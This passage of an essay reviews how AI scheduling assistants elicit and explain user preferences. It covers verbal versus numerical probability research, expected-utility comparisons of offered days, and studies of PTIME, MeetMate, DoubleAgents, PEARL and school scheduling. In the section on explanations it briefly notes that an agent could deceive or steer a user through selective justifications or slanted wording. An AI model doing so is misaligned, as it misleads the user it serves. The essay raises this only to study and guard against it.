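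Using words doesn't seem to make the speaker's own judgement much worse either. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, had 21 people judge how likely 600 factual statements were to be true. Accuracy scores were nearly identical for words and numbers, but people were more overconfident when they used words.

These results don't support the claim that words are easier to understand. People take less time to pick the larger of two numbers than to pick which of two phrases expresses a higher probability. Dhami and Mandel also reject the common belief that words are especially helpful to people who are bad with numbers. Words are easier mainly for the person who produces them. That is a reason to let the user speak in words, but it gives little guidance on how the agent should reply.

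The format also affects what people pay attention to. When participants ranked gambles, their rankings followed the probabilities if these were given as numbers, but followed the prizes if the probabilities were given in words. This may be why González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, found fewer conflicts between choices and bids when 60 people saw probabilities in words. People already focus on the prizes when they bid, and vague probabilities make them do the same when they choose. If an assistant tells its user that Wednesday has "a 60 percent chance" and that she would "quite like" it, she may therefore give the chance too much weight because it is stated more precisely.

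### From "likely" to "strongly prefer"

Words for strength of preference are vague in the same way as words for probability. In the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method for structuring decisions, people say whether one option is, for example, moderately or strongly better than another, and software converts the answer into a whole number from 1 to 9. Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, note that researchers had proposed several other conversion scales without enough evidence to choose between them. The results are sensitive to this choice, as Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana point out in *Contribution of the ratio scale of expert judgments*.

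Suppose the user calls Wednesday "moderately better" than Tuesday, and having no meeting is worth 0. If "moderately better" means three times as good, a 50 percent chance of Wednesday is worth 1.5 Tuesdays, and the agent should hold out for Wednesday. If it means one and a half times as good, the same chance is worth 0.75 Tuesdays, and the agent should book Tuesday.

But a numerical utility is harder for other people to interpret or check than a probability. Two people who understand percentages mean the same thing by "70 percent", and over many forecasts anyone can check how often it rained. A colleague who receives "Thursday: 0.85" can't interpret or check it this way, because only the agent knows the scale's zero point and unit. The finding that listeners prefer numbers therefore probably applies to the chance that a room will be free, and to prices and travel times, but not to utilities.

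Named days also avoid much of the vagueness of "likely". Once two people agree on the week, "Thursday" refers to exactly one day, though it remains unclear how good a day had to be to be listed. The research on verbal probabilities is therefore a stronger objection to statements such as "I'd rather avoid Friday" than to "Wednesday or Thursday".

Probability words can also carry advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than any recommendation. "Wednesday is unlikely to work" draws attention to failure, while "there's a small chance of Wednesday" draws attention to success, even if both describe the same odds. A user who expects a neutral report could be steered without noticing.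 The agent would be more honest if it gave the chance as a number and made any recommendation openly.

No published study seems to have compared day sets directly with scores. The comparison of MACBETH with direct rating comes closest, but it used categories of strength rather than lists of days. Researchers could test this directly by asking people for both a day set and scores for the same week, having an agent choose a meeting from each, and letting people pick between the two meetings without knowing which method produced which.

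### When "or" is hard

Psychologists have good evidence that people reason badly with "or". According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the possibilities that a statement allows, and make more mistakes when they have to keep more possibilities in mind. An "or" usually adds possibilities. Consider these two statements:

- Anna can come on Wednesday or Ben can come on Thursday, or both.
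- Ben can come on Thursday or Carla can come on Friday, or both.

Five combinations fit. If Ben can come, Anna and Carla each may or may not be able to, which gives four. If he can't, both of them must be able to, which gives the fifth. If each statement said "but not both", only two combinations would fit. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues gave people pairs of statements like these in 1992 and asked what followed. Most people failed to reach a correct conclusion, and they did worse with "or both" than with "but not both".

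People also have trouble making decisions when they don't know which of two things is true. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told that they had passed, 54 percent would buy it, and of those told that they had failed, 57 percent would. But when the result was due two days later, only 32 percent would buy, and 61 percent would pay a $5 fee to keep the offer open until they knew. Many were thus willing to pay for information that probably wouldn't have changed their decision. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect. They suggested that a student who passes has a reason to celebrate and a student who fails has a reason to seek consolation, but a student who doesn't know has no definite reason to go. (Attempts to repeat a related experiment with gambles have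 had mixed results.)

A user might similarly put off choosing a day because she doesn't know whether a client will attend. The assistant can ask which day she would want if the client comes, and which if he doesn't. If she gives the same answer twice, she has no reason to wait.

"Wednesday or Thursday" probably avoids both difficulties when it is an offer. The colleague can pick either day, so she doesn't have to work out which one is true. She can check her calendar for Wednesday, then for Thursday, without keeping combinations in mind. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on scheduling messages.

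The advantage disappears when alternatives are nested. "Wednesday or Thursday online" could mean that the meeting would be online on either day or only on Thursday. If the assistant adds "unless Anna is away, in which case Tuesday, or Friday if the large room is free", the colleague has to consider two unknown facts as well as the days. The assistant should first find out whether Anna is away and whether the room is free, so that it can send a flat list of complete options, such as "Wednesday in person or Thursday online".

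### Which days to offer

A short list is easy to read, but the agent still has to decide which days to put on it. Suppose it has inferred that the user's utilities are 0.9 for Wednesday, 0.85 for Thursday, 0.55 for Tuesday, 0.2 for Monday, 0 for Friday and 0 for no meeting. Each day has a 0.5 probability of suiting the colleague, independently of the others. She picks at random among the offered days that suit her.

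If the agent offers *n* days without ranking them, the chance that at least one suits her is 1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>. Since she is equally likely to end up with any of them, the expected utility is

(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>) × average utility of the offered days

For "Wednesday or Thursday", this is 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.656.

| Offer | Chance of a meeting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 50% | 0.450 |
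| Wednesday or Thursday | 75% | 0.656 |
| Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday | 88% | 0.671 |
| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday | 94% | 0.586 |
| Wednesday or Thursday; Tuesday only if neither | 88% | 0.725 |
| Wednesday; if not, Thursday; if not, Tuesday | 88% | 0.731 |

Adding Tuesday to the plain list makes a meeting more likely, but the colleague may now pick Tuesday when Wednesday would also have suited her. The two effects nearly cancel. The longer list is better only if Tuesday is worth more than 0.5 to the user, so a small error in the agent's estimate of 0.55 could make adding Tuesday the wrong choice. Whether to add Tuesday also depends on how busy the colleague is. If each day had a 0.8 probability of suiting her, adding Tuesday would lower the expected utility from 0.84 to 0.76.

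Making Tuesday a fallback removes this cost. The colleague considers it only when neither of the better days suits her, which happens a quarter of the time, and it then suits her half the time:

0.656 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725

Including the fallback helps whenever the user would rather meet on Tuesday than not meet, so the agent no longer needs an accurate number for Tuesday. If the colleague overlooks the condition and reads the offer as a plain list of three days, the result is 0.671, which is still slightly better than leaving Tuesday out.

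Ranking Wednesday above Thursday adds only 0.006, because their scores are close. The best possible result, in which the colleague always picks the user's favourite among the days that suit her, is 0.744. She needs the user's ranking of the four days from Monday to Thursday to achieve this, but not the scores. The seven words "Wednesday or Thursday; Tuesday only if neither" achieve 97 percent of the best possible result.

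Real colleagues don't pick a day at random. If this one took Tuesday whenever she could, the plain list of three days would be worth only 0.603, less than "Wednesday or Thursday". The ranked offer would still be worth 0.725, as long as she respected the order.

### What a short answer can hide

After sending the offer, the agent might tell its user, "I suggested Wednesday or Thursday, with Tuesday as a fallback." That is true, but she can't tell from it how close the days are in preference or what the agent based its view of Tuesday on.

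The order of two nearly tied options is the least serious thing to omit. Here the order of Wednesday and Thursday is worth 0.006, and the message rightly treats the days alike. "You prefer Wednesday" would also be true, but it could mislead her into turning down a colleague who asked for Thursday, or paying extra for a room on Wednesday, for a difference of 0.05.

A guess is harder to spot, because the agent would use the same words for Tuesday whether the user had asked for it or the agent had inferred it from what other people like. The message "Tuesday is your next best day" can also hide a trade-off that the user would dispute. For example, the agent may have ranked Tuesday above Monday because it assumed that a short journey matters more to her than a quiet office, but the wording makes the ranking sound like a fact about Tuesday.

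Sun's standard is that an explanation should help people predict a system's behaviour as well as trust it. A smooth summary may earn trust without helping anyone predict anything. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent can use its model of a user's beliefs to deceive her. Prediction is the safer standard because it can be checked. If the user has read the summary and can't say what the agent would do when only Monday is left, the summary has omitted something she may need.

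One remedy is to show the comparison that decided the matter: "I kept Tuesday as a fallback because last month you chose a Tuesday meeting over skipping the week." She can check this against her memory. If the agent has no such comparison, it should say it is guessing. An agent with dozens of her answers might pick whichever one sounds most convincing. To guard against this, it can remove that answer and recalculate, and if the offer stays the same, that answer alone didn't decide it.

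For a trade-off such as the one between a short journey and a quiet office, reading the inferred rule back to her works better, because a correction also improves later decisions. But she may agree to any sentence that sounds reasonable, and the agent may lack the words for her real reason. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system can wrongly settle on a hypothesis that uses only the concepts it already has. If she keeps refusing Thursday evenings because of a choir rehearsal, an agent that represents only days, hours and places may conclude that she dislikes late meetings. When their system for explaining plans can't find any explanation in the user's concepts, it treats this as a sign that a concept is missing. A scheduling agent could likewise ask, "Is there something about Thursdays that I don't know?" when its rules fit her answers badly.

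The agent can also give figures on request, but many users won't ask for them. Dhami and Mandel describe attempts to clarify the probability words in climate reports. Printing the intended range in brackets after each word raised agreement with the official meaning from 28 to 54 percent. When readers had to open a table or hover over a word to see the range, only about half did. The agent should therefore put anything that could change the user's mind in the message itself.

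The figures also need a unit she can understand. "Thursday: 0.85" doesn't have one, but the agent can restate it as a gamble. Dividing 0.85 by Wednesday's 0.9 gives about 0.94, so Thursday is about as good for her as a 94 percent chance of meeting on Wednesday and a 6 percent chance of no meeting. For Tuesday, the chance of meeting on Wednesday would be 61 percent. Because such gambles are hard to judge, the agent should show them only to users who want to inspect the numbers.

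An agent that added all of this to every message would soon annoy its user. It can state only the guesses and trade-offs that would change the booking if they were wrong, and mention a near tie in a few words. Here, it could write: "I've offered Wednesday or Thursday, which look about equally good for you. I've added Tuesday as a fallback because I'm guessing you'd rather meet then than not at all. Let me know if that's wrong."

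## Scheduling assistants that work this way

Calendar assistants that let users state preferences in words but use numbers internally have existed for about twenty years. PTIME (Personalized Time Management) is an early example. SRI International, a California research institute, developed it as part of CALO, a six-year project to build an office assistant that learns about its user.

*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) describes how PTIME handles requests that no free slot satisfies. In its example, Alice wants 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon, but the three have no common free time then. To be useful, an assistant has to know that Alice would rather meet for the full 90 minutes on Tuesday morning than shorten the meeting to an hour, as some people would.

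### What the user tells PTIME

The team first interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI about how they schedule meetings. People mentioned many of the same factors but differed considerably in how much each one mattered to them. The team then drew on the interviews and earlier research to choose seven criteria: time window, length, conflicts with other meetings, location, participants, changes to existing meetings, and other participants' preferences.

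A new PTIME user sees panels about her general preferences and can skip any of them. In one, she sorts seven criteria into four groups by importance. PTIME turns her answers into statements such as "overlap is more important for me than duration", treats them as constraints, and computes numbers that satisfy them. If her statements conflict, PTIME relaxes or removes some without asking her, because the researchers thought that involving her would cause more confusion than it was worth. If she skips every panel, all the criteria count equally.

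She then types each request in short phrases, such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and can add that she would prefer 3 p.m. or that Bob is optional. PTIME displays its interpretation of the request and suggests phrases she could use. The team reports that users preferred this to filling in a form.

PTIME searches for schedules that come close to the user's request and displays a selection. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reports that PTIME typically displayed ten schedules, some because they scored well and others because they were different. When a schedule departs from the request, PTIME explains how in a short sentence.

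The list can also prompt her to state a preference she hadn't thought to mention. In an imagined conversation from *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, an early design paper by the PTIME team, the assistant offers a Monday meeting without Bob and a Tuesday meeting that overlaps a seminar. The user replies that she doesn't mind some overlaps and asks for more options like the second.

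### A bonus for getting both

PTIME needs a formula that combines an option's scores on the seven criteria into one number. A weighted sum would be the simplest, but it assumes that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same however the option does on the others. Berry and colleagues concluded from their interviews and from earlier work that people's scheduling preferences don't behave this way, so they used a Choquet integral, which can represent interactions between criteria. With two criteria, it is

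*F* = *a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂ + *a*₁₂ × min(*z*₁, *z*₂)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the option's scores on the two criteria, and min(*z*₁, *z*₂) is the lower of them. The first two terms are a weighted sum, and the third adds a bonus that depends on the lower score.

Suppose the user asks for a 90-minute workshop with her whole team, and scores run from 0 to 1. The weighted sum below gives length and attendance weights of 0.5 each. The Choquet integral gives them 0.25 each and puts the remaining 0.5 on their interaction.

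| Option | Length | Attendance | Weighted sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full length, almost nobody comes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Very short, everybody comes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| About half the length, half the team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she thinks a workshop is pointless without both enough time and enough people, she will want the compromise. No weighted sum can rank it first, because for any weights that add up to 1, the first two options' scores add up to 1.1. At least one of them therefore scores 0.55 or more, while the compromise always scores 0.5. The Choquet integral ranks the compromise first.

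A negative *a*₁₂ means the criteria can substitute for each other. A user who has to pick up a child at five might be happy with either an early slot or a room near the school, and gain little from having both.

Covering every combination of seven criteria would take 128 coefficients, so PTIME ignores interactions among three or more. That leaves 28, one for each criterion and one for each of the 21 pairs. The researchers also left out some criteria that people had mentioned, such as how much a new meeting disrupts the rest of the calendar, because including them would have made the search for schedules too hard.

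The formula also relies on a comparison the user never made. Taking the lower of two scores makes sense only if 0.5 for length is as good as 0.5 for attendance. PTIME's designers supplied that common scale, since the user only sorted criteria into groups.

### What PTIME learned from choices

PTIME improves its model from the user's choices, without interrupting her with questions. It treats the schedule she picks as better for her than the others on the list, and looks for coefficients consistent with that choice.

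If she picks the compromise workshop, for example, its score of 0.5 should be higher than the other scores in the table. Suppose that length and attendance have the same coefficient *a*, which leaves 1 − 2*a* for the interaction. The full-length option then scores 0.9*a* + 0.1, which is below 0.5 only if *a* is less than 0.44, so the interaction coefficient must be greater than 0.11. From one click, the assistant has learned that she cares about getting both length and attendance, which she might have found hard to put into words, let alone express as a coefficient.

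PTIME keeps the coefficients from the panels separate from those it learns, and combines the two scores:

score = *α* × score from her stated preferences + (1 − *α*) × score from her choices

It lowers *α* over time, so her choices gradually count for more than what she said at the start.

The published evaluation gives little evidence that any of this worked as intended. Users were satisfied with the system, and an acceptable schedule was usually among the first three listed. In artificial tests with consistent feedback, the learning method found the right coefficients. But the preferences people entered in the panels correlated only weakly with the researchers' measure of their true preferences. With human users, the team couldn't show that a model based on the panels was better than one with random coefficients, or that learning from choices brought the model closer to what users wanted.

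Berry and colleagues blame the small number of participants, the shortage of data and the difficulty of finding out what people truly prefer. Many requests were also too easy. When most of the options are acceptable, a bad model does little harm, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of the model's quality.

The researchers also suspected that people took the first acceptable schedule. That would undermine the learning, because PTIME orders the list. A user who accepts the top schedule without reading the rest appears to confirm PTIME's ranking, even if she would have preferred the eighth.

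Looking back on the evaluation, Yorke-Smith, one of PTIME's developers, concluded that the team had mostly measured improvement from learning in a controlled setting and had paid too little attention to whether the assistant was useful and usable. Yorke-Smith also noted that testing a whole system can give a misleading picture of one component. *PTIME* (2011), a later journal article by Berry and colleagues, reports an evaluation of how useful people thought the system was, which doesn't show whether its 28 numbers were right.

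### Sentences that become code

PTIME can't represent a preference that falls outside its seven criteria. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this restriction with MeetMate, an early assistant that combines a language model with constraint programming. Constraint programming searches for the option that best satisfies a list of conditions.

The researchers began by asking 64 employees of a technology company to keep a diary for a week of the meetings they scheduled. The participants gave 211 preferences in response to suggested times for 114 meetings, and about half concerned the day or the time. Others depended on facts missing from the calendar, such as when someone had to collect a child. A fixed set of criteria would have missed many of these preferences.

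In MeetMate, the user enters the participants, the length and the period in a form, and then chats. When she types "I have to meet before 11am", the system works in four steps:

1. A language model decides what to do with the message. It can add a constraint, delete one, change a constraint's priority, ask for a new suggestion or reply to the user.
2. A second prompt checks whether the system has the information that the constraint needs. It should reject a request for a sunny day, for example, because MeetMate has no weather data.
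3. A third prompt writes a short Python function that returns "true" for every time before eleven and "false" for every other time.
4. An ordinary program tests all the available times and returns the one with the highest score, or several good ones spread over different days.

A time's score is the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies. The user never sees these weights. The language model ranks the constraints by estimating their priority from the user's wording, so "need" might put a constraint first and "if possible" might put it fourth. The program then chooses weights that make each constraint outweigh everything below it.

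This turns a ranking into a much stronger claim. Suppose the list is "after eleven", "Anna can come" and "Ben can come", with weights of 4, 2 and 1. MeetMate suggests a slot at noon with neither colleague, which scores 4, over one at ten with both, which scores 3, even though the user may have said only that she'd like to meet after eleven. Since each function returns only true or false, a slot at 10:45 also counts as no better than one at eight.

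Each suggested time comes with a sentence about its advantages and drawbacks, for example that it is before eleven but Anton can't attend. The researchers found no invented claims in these summaries during their user study. But users couldn't see the list of priorities, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation.

### Errors the user can't see

Lawless and colleagues tested the translation into code by comparing functions written by language models with functions written by software developers, using preferences from the diaries. When GPT-4 wrote the functions after a step that shortened each preference, 97 percent of them ran. These functions accepted 94 percent of the meeting times that satisfied the preference, and 96 percent of the times they accepted satisfied it. The check for missing information was right only about 80 percent of the time.

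Ten people then used MeetMate, running on the older GPT-3, to schedule meetings at a fictitious company. They found it easy to say what they wanted, and some discovered preferences as they went along. One participant insisted on always taking the first time when everyone was free, but refused a 5:30 p.m. meeting after starting work at seven. Seven of the ten preferred to see several suggestions at once.

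The researchers counted 14 errors by the language model.

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code does the wrong thing | 6 | "After 11am" becomes "before 11am" |
| The code uses a different definition | 2 | A meeting that ends after noon counts as "in the afternoon" |
| The system misjudges whether it can handle a constraint | 3 | It rejects "2–3pm because it's sunny" for lack of weather data |
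| The system takes the wrong action | 3 | It changes the priority of a colleague's attendance when asked to move the start time |

Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of the first kind. Even with better programming, the assistant would still have to ask a user what she means by "afternoon".

Participants had no way to find the cause of an error, so they couldn't tell whether the system had misinterpreted a request or was unable to carry it out. When the code reversed a request to meet within 24 hours, one person made up a different explanation for the odd suggestion. Another rewrote the same preference four times. PTIME's display of its interpretation would have helped with some of these problems, though an English summary can be correct even when the code is wrong.

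The study doesn't report how often MeetMate found people the meeting they wanted, because the sessions were too open-ended for success rates to mean much. The researchers also made most of the tasks deliberately difficult, to provoke reactions and expose weaknesses.

### Written rules instead of weights

Some newer assistants store preferences as ordinary sentences. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps someone organise a series of talks by emailing speakers, following up and assigning dates. The user starts with a set of rules in English, such as one to stop contacting a speaker after three unanswered emails, and can edit any of them. For each step, the assistant proposes a plan and highlights the rule behind it, and the user approves or changes the plan.

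The assistant adds rules as unexpected cases come up. If a speaker asks to present by video and no rule covers this, the assistant stops and asks the user. When the user types "Zoom is allowed", it answers the speaker and stores a new rule. The user can also rehearse with simulated speakers, who raise in minutes problems that might take weeks to appear in real emails.

Ten people used the system in simulation on two days. Their ratings of how much they relied on it rose from 4.9 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it write emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Their comfort with letting it send emails unreviewed stayed much lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3, and it hardly changed for emails that ask a speaker to clarify something. Two organisers also used the assistant for three real events, lasting from 4 to 12 days, and approved every action themselves.

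These measures cover comfort and reliance. They don't show whether the final programme was the one the organiser would have liked best, and there was no other system for comparison. The rules are also harder for the software to use than for a person to read. In a separate test, the assistant's selection of relevant rules had an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 means it found all the right rules and no wrong ones. The rules also give little indication of how strong each preference is. If one rule is to fill every date and another is not to pester busy speakers, the language model has to decide which matters more.

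In *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the assistant writes the rules itself by watching what the user decides. In each round, it must accept one of up to five overlapping events, and it then receives feedback. It keeps a short list of strategies in English, such as which people or topics take priority, and can read or revise the list before each decision.

The researchers tested this on ten synthetic users, including executives and academics, with 104 decisions each over a simulated year. Hidden priority rules determined the right answer for each decision. Language models available at the time did badly without special training and barely improved over the year, with GPT-5 wrong 35 percent of the time.

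| Version of a small language model, Qwen3-4B | Average error |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% |
| Untrained, with the list of strategies | 41% |
| Trained to imitate correct decisions | 27% |
| PEARL | 12% |

PEARL trains the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for making correct decisions, ranking the right event near the top and using the list. Its error rate fell by 76 percent between the first and last quarters of the year, so it learned about each user. The list contributed little on its own, and the table doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked without it.

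The same generator produced the simulated users for training and testing. Each user follows stable rules, and each conflict has exactly one right answer, so no user is indifferent or torn between two meetings. Li and colleagues note that a real person might decline a meeting because she is tired or not in the mood, and nothing in her calendar would show it. An assistant could also infer a rule from a choice that didn't follow one. Because PEARL's strategies are in English, a user could in principle correct them, but the experiment included no real users.

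### Talking without revealing the table

Researchers know exactly what synthetic users want. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) used this knowledge to measure how much an assistant gains by talking to its user instead of acting on a single request. The task was to give each of ten schools in San Francisco one of three starting times, which allows 59,049 schedules.

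A language model played each of 436 users, such as a parent or a head teacher. Each user had a hidden utility function, a weighted sum of three parts: how early or late one particular school starts, whether few enough students start at the same time, and whether the average change in starting times is small enough. The users knew their own utility functions but had instructions to talk like ordinary people, so a parent might say that dropping a child off before eight is hard for the family.

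| What the assistant had to work with | Average share of best possible utility | Found a best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Existing default proposal | 56% | 8.3% |
| One ordinary message | 70% | 16.7% |
| One message, with instructions to share everything | 75% | 26.3% |
| A conversation | 93% | 65.1% |

The researchers attribute the gain partly to users leaving out some preferences at first. Someone may ask for a later start and mention crowding only after seeing a schedule in which too many students arrive at once. This resembles the MeetMate participant who discovered a dislike of late meetings.

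But a conversation also gives the assistant more attempts. It ran its scheduling program about six times per conversation, and six independent attempts with a 16.7 percent chance each would succeed at least once 67 percent of the time, very close to the observed 65.1 percent. Repetition without learning about the user would do worse than 67 percent, because the attempts weren't independent and some users are harder to satisfy than others. Some of the gain probably comes from learning about the user and some from trying again, and the comparison can't separate them.

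Trying again works so well here because each simulated user can use a tool that computes the utility of any proposed schedule from the hidden table. The conversation stops as soon as the tool returns the highest possible value. If it ends earlier, the best schedule mentioned at any point still counts. A real parent might overlook the best schedule, or accept an earlier one because she was tired of the conversation.

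The experiment also compared users who spoke vaguely with an equal number who gave precise figures, such as a maximum number of students starting at once. The tool told some users only whether a schedule was the best possible, and told others which of their goals the schedule met.

| What the tool told the user | Vague users | Precise users |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the schedule was the best possible | 44.0% | 70.6% |
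| Which goals it met | 69.7% | 76.1% |

The percentages are the shares of conversations that produced a best schedule. Precision helped a lot when users got little feedback, but much less when they could say what was wrong with a proposal. This is encouraging for an assistant that takes preferences in words, as long as its user can explain her objections.

It doesn't test words against utility scores, though, because the precise users gave limits on students and minutes, which anyone can check against a schedule. None of them had to say that an early start was worth 0.5. They could also read the right limits from their tables, whereas a real head teacher might name a limit without knowing whether 2,000 or 2,300 students would be too many.

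Drossman and colleagues also found a way to avoid errors like MeetMate's reversed inequality. They compared assistants that write their own code with one that can only use a few tested operations, such as forbidding a starting time or changing the weight of a goal. In one conversation, a code-writing assistant suggested leaving some schools without a starting time, the user agreed, and the assistant rewrote the model to allow it. The restricted assistant couldn't make that mistake. It found an optimal schedule in 65.1 percent of conversations, compared with 54.8 percent for the best code-writing version. However, it can't act on a preference that its designers didn't foresee.

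### When the experimenter supplies the utilities

Negotiation experiments also often use hidden point tables, and some still did in 2026. Researchers give each participant, human or software agent, a sheet that might assign 40 points to a Wednesday meeting, 25 to Thursday and 10 to a nearby room. They then count the points each side gets from the agreement.

Giving participants a sheet of scores is a good way to compare bargaining strategies, because the researchers can calculate the best possible deal. But it doesn't test how well an agent can find out what someone wants. A participant who reads "40" on a sheet doesn't have to judge how much she likes Wednesdays, and no anchor or change in wording will alter the number. If such an experiment compared scores with words, scores would have an unfair advantage, because participants could copy them from the sheet. A high total shows that an agent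 can bargain well with known utilities, but doesn't show whether it could have learned them from its user.

The scheduling studies face the opposite difficulty when they use real people.

| System | What it stores | Who used it in the tests | Main evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTIME | 28 coefficients | A small number of real users | Satisfaction, and acceptable options near the top |
| MeetMate | An ordered list of short programs | 10 people, with fictitious meetings | Their comments |
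| DoubleAgents | Rules and email templates in English | 10 people in simulation, 2 organisers of real events | Ratings of comfort and reliance |
| PEARL | Strategies in English | 10 synthetic users | Agreement with hidden rules |
| School scheduling | Settings of a scheduling model | 436 simulated users | Share of the best possible hidden utility |

Two of the studies had an exact measure of what users wanted, but neither involved real users. Among the studies with real users, only the PTIME study tried to measure their true preferences, and its results were inconclusive. The five systems show that software can turn ordinary language or past choices into a form it can compute with, and that people are willing to work this way. They provide much less evidence that the result matches what a real person prefers.

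None of them compared numerical with symbolic input from real users either. PTIME's comparison of typed phrases with a form came closest, but both were ways to enter meeting details.

Experience with PTIME suggests that a comparison of scores and words should use requests hard enough that many of the available options are bad. Otherwise the people who give scores and the people who use words will both be satisfied whatever they tell the agent. A third group should also get an agent with random preferences. If that group is just as happy with its meetings, the experiment can't show whether scores or words are better.
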